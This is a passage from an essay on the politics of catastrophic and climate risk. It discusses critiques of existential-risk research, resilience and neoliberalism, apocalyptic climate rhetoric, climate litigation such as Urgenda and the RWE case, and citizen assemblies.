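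Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty then banned hostile uses of such methods and seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that governments can sometimes abandon a technology, but it is weak evidence that they would give up one that promised a larger military or commercial advantage.

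Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the science of catastrophes from the ethics of possible futures and to state their moral and factual assumptions. They also want researchers to learn from disaster research, which examines vulnerability and the side effects of responses as well as the hazard. They think the field should recruit people with more varied values and submit its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

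### Replies from within the field

Some of the paper's readers in the field replied that people can reach similar priorities without any of the three beliefs. Suppose 8 billion ordinary people live on Earth at any time for the next 100,000 years, and each lives for 80 years. That makes 1,250 generations, or 10 trillion people. If each counts for 1 per cent as much as a person alive today, together they count for as much as 100 billion people alive today.

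The one-in-a-million reduction would then be worth about 108,000 lives, compared with 8,000 if only living people count. A modest concern for the future makes extinction much more important. But the rival policy, which saves a million people, would still be worth more, so the larger assumptions matter too.

A commenter complained that Cremer and Kemp's paper neglected the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic decision and dismissed the case for differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to point out open questions and that no paper could address every counterargument. That answer is reasonable for technology, where they mainly ask for evidence, but weaker for democracy, because they propose that citizens should judge the field's recommendations. Living voters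 may care about their grandchildren, but they also benefit from passing burdens on to them.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence for democracy is mostly general. They note that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and they cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than uniform groups of more capable individuals. None of this shows that citizens could estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic. The evidence better supports letting citizens decide which losses are worth risking. Having experts estimate the probabilities and citizens make that decision would fit the separation of science from ethics that Cremer and Kemp recommend.

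The paper's reception also raised the question of who can safely criticize a field. Cremer and Kemp report that some readers of drafts, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared offending important funders. Several funders then said publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone, and the philosopher William MacAskill offered to help find money for more of it. Cremer and Kemp say they don't know whether the fears were justified. But researchers may censor themselves even if no funder would retaliate, and they are more likely to do so when there are few funders.

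### When those who produce a danger go unnamed

Riskification should draw attention to people's own part in a danger, but officials still choose which conditions to address. If the sea floods a coastal village, the conditions include the low ground where the villagers live and the emissions that raised the sea level. A programme that addresses only the low ground may teach the villagers to build on stilts. This could save many lives without anyone discussing the part played by oil companies and governments that subsidize oil.

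Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe, then political scientists at the University of Hamburg, found a small example of this in the wording of climate documents. In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", which places the danger in human activity. International organizations later wrote of "dangerous climate change", a phrase that presents the climate as the danger and leaves out the people interfering with it. This may be only shorthand. The United Nations Development Programme used the newer phrase in its 2007 report on human development, but also devoted a chapter to cutting emissions.

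Blaming a disaster on the climate can also shield local people who share responsibility for it. In September 2023, two dams above the Libyan city of Derna collapsed after exceptionally heavy rain, and the flood killed thousands of people. Marwa Daoudy, writing in *At the crossroads*, a forum by Austin, Chandler and colleagues, argues that the catastrophe would not have happened if Libya's warring parties had maintained the dams. A Libyan court later sentenced twelve current and former officials to prison. A full account of the deaths would include both these officials and the countries whose emissions make extreme rain more likely.

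Daoudy makes a similar point about hunger, which people often blame on drought. Whether a family eats also depends on its income, who owns the land and how the government manages food and water. She therefore wants climate policy to include reparations and to rely less on knowledge produced in rich countries. This would change what officials count as a cause, but they would still need a way to divide the blame between a negligent ministry and distant greenhouse gas emitters.

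Researchers have made some progress with that division. In 2014, Richard Heede traced 63 per cent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. His figures make it harder to claim that nobody in particular caused the problem. People can still argue about whether the producer, the driver or the government that built the motorway is responsible, because most of these emissions came from customers burning the fuel.

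### Resilience and the retreat of the state

The best-known criticism of resilience is that governments use it to hand over their responsibilities. In 2011, Jeremy Walker and Melinda Cooper gave this criticism a history by connecting resilience to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who studied how ecosystems persist through shocks, and to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought no planner could know enough to direct an economy. Both men described systems that organize themselves without central control. If society is such a system, a government should provide a framework and let people adapt. Many critics associate this conclusion with neoliberalism, a way of governing that relies on markets, competition and individual responsibility.

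According to Finkenbusch (2022), in *Resilience as the Policing of Critique*, Jonathan Joseph thinks that governments first describe the world as too complex to predict or control, then tell individuals to survive in it by showing initiative. The state still sets the agenda and monitors the results. For example, a city might cut its budget for flood defences, send out leaflets about emergency kits and then check that neighbourhood groups have a plan. A homeowner with savings can buy a pump, but a tenant in a basement flat may not be able to afford one or have permission to install it.

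Brad Evans and Julian Reid object that resilience leads people to give up hope of ever being secure and to accept living with danger. People who believe this have less reason to demand that anyone remove the danger. The argument is convincing for dangers that a government could prevent, such as the collapse of a neglected dam. It is much less convincing for earthquakes, since nobody can prevent them and residents who learn to live with them can still make political demands, such as for safe schools.

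There is evidence that local self-help can work. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich argues that communities with close social ties can recover from disasters even when they are poor and receive little outside help. Finkenbusch contrasts this view with research by Jon Coaffee and colleagues on counterterrorism in British cities, which found that officials were spreading responsibility for managing risk among many organizations. The two findings are compatible, because strong neighbourhoods may save lives and a finance ministry may still cite them as a reason to spend less.

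### Can resilience be separated from neoliberalism?

In a 2014 article on environmental security, Corry argued that critics had tied resilience too closely to neoliberalism. In his account, resilience, unlike defence, can involve changing the threatened system. Whether this change relies on markets depends on who carries it out and who pays.

Dutch flood policy shows the difference. Under Room for the River, a programme that cost about €2.3 billion, the government moved dikes inland and lowered flood plains at more than 30 places rather than leaving households to buy their own protection. In one polder, an area of low-lying land behind dikes, farmers who faced losing their land proposed rebuilding their farms on raised mounds, and the authorities adopted the idea. The government still decided that the river needed more space, so the farmers influenced the means much more than the goal.

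The last few years have strengthened Corry's case. In *Revisiting 'resilience'*, Collier, Cox and colleagues (2025) argue that governments now treat resilience as a state responsibility and use it to justify very large interventions. The studies they collect cover American spending on infrastructure that can withstand a changing climate, policies to bring supply chains under closer control, and public support for disaster insurance. In Britain, critics demanded more government in the name of resilience when they told the official COVID-19 inquiry that austerity after the financial crisis had left health services short of money and protective equipment. Namibia's government is investing both in oil and in hydrogen made with renewable energy, so that the economy can cope whether or not the rest of the world gives up fossil fuels.

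Collier and colleagues do not claim that neoliberal resilience has vanished. In his own contribution, Stephen Collier argues that governments swing between relying on the state and relying on the market because each fails in its own way. An example soon followed in the United States, where the federal disaster agency announced in April 2025 that it would end a large grant programme for resilient infrastructure. Twenty states sued to keep it. The lawsuit shows that resilience can be politically contested, but not that residents had much say in which projects the programme funded. Even when public funding answers the complaint that the state has withdrawn, the complaint that experts make the decisions remains.

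Finkenbusch thinks the standard critique has a different weakness. It works by exposing people in power who claim to know everything, but planners who promote resilience often begin by admitting that they cannot know or control the future, and then ask for local knowledge. In Walker and Cooper's phrase, resilience can "metabolize critique into its internal dynamic". If villagers complain that a flood plan ignores their experience, for example, the planners can hold another workshop and improve the plan, while the villagers may still have had no chance to ask why a company upstream drained the wetland.

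Finkenbusch recommends the approach of the French sociologist Luc Boltanski, who starts from people's own complaints about their circumstances. Researchers then help them compare their situation with that of others and look for a common explanation. Villagers on one river might learn that villagers on three others have the same problem, caused by the same drainage policy. They would then have a reason to organize against the policy as well as improve their own plan. Finkenbusch's argument is theoretical, and he does not test whether the approach works. He also accepts that the older critique remains convincing where a resilience programme does shift responsibility to individuals or markets.

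### From apocalypse to carbon markets

In a 2012 study, Methmann and Rothe asked why politicians and organizations described warming as a catastrophe yet mostly proposed technical and gradual measures. Methmann and Rothe analysed metaphors and storylines in three sets of texts. The first covered cuts in emissions and included documents by Greenpeace, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The second covered adaptation and included documents by the United Nations Development Programme, the World Bank and a coalition of campaign groups. The third covered security and consisted of the UN Security Council's 2007 debate on climate change, with 72 speeches by national delegates.

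The same kind of language appeared throughout. Speakers compared climate change to the world wars, presented humanity as a single victim and said that time was running out. The documents on emissions combined these warnings with distrust of politicians and hope in clean technology, finance and carbon markets. Those on adaptation described the future as too unpredictable for ordinary planning and recommended making local communities resilient. In the Security Council, delegates spoke of war, but one said that it was "not a struggle against anyone". The delegates supported the existing climate treaties and help for vulnerable countries more than any military response.

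Methmann and Rothe concluded that apocalyptic language helps to produce managerial measures. A danger to the whole planet makes individual politicians look too small to deal with it, so people turn to technical systems. If all of humanity is on the same side, there is no enemy to use exceptional measures against. Methmann and Rothe use the term "security paradox" for the greatest threats leading to the most routine responses.

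The evidence shows that apocalyptic language and moderate proposals appear together, but it is weaker on whether the language causes the moderation. The study covers international organizations partly because they are unlikely to take extreme positions. The World Bank has no police or army, and it recommends finance and technology for many problems that nobody calls apocalyptic. Isolating the effect of the language would require comparing these documents with the same organizations' advice on less dramatic dangers. The Security Council is a better test because it can authorize force. But several governments doubted in 2007 that climate change was the council's business, which might explain its restraint just as well.

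The Belgian geographer Erik Swyngedouw made a related argument in 2010. He thought that presenting humanity as the victim and carbon dioxide as the enemy creates a false agreement, because everyone can favour less carbon dioxide without discussing who owns the energy industry, who profits from it or what kind of economy people want. In his view, politics requires disagreement about such questions, and without it experts manage the gas while the social order stays as it is.

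However, managerial measures do not always suppress disagreement. A carbon tax is a typical technical instrument, yet in 2018 a planned rise in French fuel tax set off the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) protests, which forced the government to abandon the plan. Many protesters lived in places without good public transport and asked why they should pay more while richer people paid less tax. This was the kind of conflict that Swyngedouw thought climate policy suppressed. The protests partly support his view, though, because they began only after the government had designed the tax.

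### Who has to answer for a risk?

Beck expected risk to create conflict. He used "organized irresponsibility" to describe situations in which many people contribute to a danger and the rules of proof let each of them deny blame. A factory owner can point to a hundred other factories and demand proof that his smoke made a particular child ill. Beck thought people would therefore begin to fight over the rules about who has to prove what, which evidence counts and who pays compensation. On this view, calling something a risk may open a dispute, because a risk comes from somebody's decisions.

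The Danish political scientist Karen Lund Petersen found such disputes in counterterrorism. When governments treated terrorism as a risk, they asked private companies to help protect airports, power stations and supply chains. This raised the question of whether a company owes that protection to the nation or only to its customers and shareholders. Transferring responsibility in this way does not necessarily remove politics, since it may take a decision out of parliament but start an argument in boardrooms, where the public has less influence.

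### What courts have done with climate risk

Climate lawsuits test whether knowledge about a risk can create enforceable duties. In the Netherlands, the Urgenda foundation sued the government for doing too little to cut emissions. According to an international scientific assessment, rich countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2020 to keep warming within agreed limits. In 2015, a court in The Hague made the bottom of that range a legal minimum, ordering the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019 on human rights grounds. The country narrowly met the target, helped by the fall in activity during the pandemic.

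Other cases show that scientific evidence alone is not enough to win in court. In 2020, an American appeals court accepted that young plaintiffs had strong evidence of the danger from climate change but ruled that only the elected branches of government could provide the remedy they wanted. In 2021, a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeals court cancelled the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no accepted percentage cut that it could impose on a single company.

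In May 2025, a court in Hamm used an estimate of probability to decide a claim against the German energy company RWE. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, had sued RWE in 2015 because a growing glacial lake threatened to flood his city. Heede's research attributed 0.47 per cent of industrial emissions to RWE, and Lliuya asked the company to pay that share of the cost of protection, about €17,000. The court rejected his claim because experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 per cent. But it held that large emitters could in principle be liable for such dangers, even to people on another continent.

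The judgment involved a value choice as well as a measurement. The court considered a 1 per cent chance of damage to one house, although the lake also threatened many other people. If the law had allowed the court to consider the whole city, the same probability would have meant a much larger expected loss. The public could at least read and dispute the court's reasons, which is seldom possible with an assumption in an official's spreadsheet.

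On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this duty also binds states outside the climate treaties. A government may breach it by failing to control emissions, for instance by granting licences to look for oil or subsidizing fossil fuels. It may then have to stop the conduct and compensate injured countries that can show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and their injury.

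The opinion is a counterexample to the claim that risk language must leave the producers of a danger unnamed. It assigns duties to states and uses scientific assessments to judge what they should have known and done. But advisory opinions are not binding, and no international police force can make a large emitter comply. Even binding judgments may have limited effect. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Switzerland's climate policy violated human rights, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

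Critics of these lawsuits say that judges take politics out of climate policy by moving decisions away from parliament. They are partly right when a court sets the percentage by which emissions must fall, but most of the successful judgments let elected politicians decide how to achieve the cuts. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law lacked enough detail about cuts after 2030 and so left too much of the burden to the young. Parliament then had to debate and pass stricter targets, so the lawsuit gave it more to decide.

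### Urgency and routine compared

Securitization closes debate by leaving no time for it, and anyone who asks about cost or alternatives appears to endanger everyone else. Riskification leaves plenty of time, but it also closes debate because it turns the issue into a procedure. The decision then seems to be about choosing the right discount rate or filling in a form correctly, and few people feel entitled to an opinion.

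The World Bank is an example of closure by routine. Its founding agreement forbids it to interfere in the politics of member states, so its lawyers used to have to decide whether reforming police and courts fell within its mandate. Van Den Meerssche and Gordon (2020), in *'A new normative architecture'*, describe how risk management replaced this kind of legal evaluation as the bank expanded its work on criminal justice. Staff now treat legal and political difficulties that could once have led a lawyer to forbid a project as risks to manage, and the procedure has no obvious place for asking whether the bank should do this work at all.

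Emergency rule is easier to notice than riskification because it usually begins with a public announcement. Openly exceptional proposals also attract objections because people can see at once what they involve. For example, in the forum by Austin and colleagues, Floyd argues that extraordinary measures short of war, such as preventive drone strikes on illegal loggers, may sometimes be legitimate. A change to the assumptions in a flood model might affect more people than a drone strike, but most of them would never hear of it.

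The two approaches are more evenly matched in how easily they can be reversed. An emergency decree is a single act that a court or parliament can cancel, but cancelling it takes courage while people are afraid, and presidents have renewed some emergencies for decades. Changing a discount rate or adding a public hearing doesn't require anyone to declare that a danger has passed, so routine closure is often easier to reverse once somebody has noticed it. But by then agencies, contractors and computer systems may depend on the old method, and no expiry date forces anyone to review it.

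An issue can also drop out of politics without being securitized or riskified. Rothe observes in the same forum that critics used to worry about security officials paying too much attention to climate change. He now also sees governments ignoring, playing down or denying its consequences. Even a bad risk programme produces documents that people can challenge, but they have very little to challenge when nobody discusses the danger.

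### Making technical choices open to challenge

Publishing assumptions would help most where value choices are hidden in models. An agency assessing a climate policy could publish the results at discount rates of 1.4 and 5 per cent and explain what each rate implies about people born later. If the policy passes at both rates, the moral disagreement does not matter for that decision. If it passes at only one, ministers have to say which rate they chose and why. Publishing the assumptions behind risk registers would be useful for the same reason, although some details about terrorism would have to stay secret. Transparency has limits, because most readers would learn nothing from a thousand-page technical appendix.

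Citizen deliberation gives people a chance to make the moral choice themselves. After the *gilets jaunes* protests, France chose 150 people by lot to propose ways of cutting emissions fairly. They heard from experts, worked for about nine months and produced 149 proposals, many of them stricter than existing policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without a filter", but he rejected three immediately, and a 2021 law weakened many others. The experiment suggests that ordinary citizens can deal with a complicated risk and that an assembly without power may disappoint its members. The government would find an assembly harder to ignore if it had to answer each proposal in parliament by a fixed date. Some members could also be assigned to argue for future generations, although nobody can check whether those generations would agree.

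Naming who is responsible matters most where responsibility has moved to individuals or disappeared. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires a particular minister to prepare policies that will keep emissions within legal limits. In May 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plan was unlawful, partly because the minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full and had received too little information about the risk that some would not. Campaigners could challenge this assumption, though it was inside a technical plan, because the Act made the minister responsible. Such a duty is less useful if whoever holds it lacks the money or power to fulfil it. A town council that has to protect its residents from floods, for example, cannot order a factory in another country to stop polluting.
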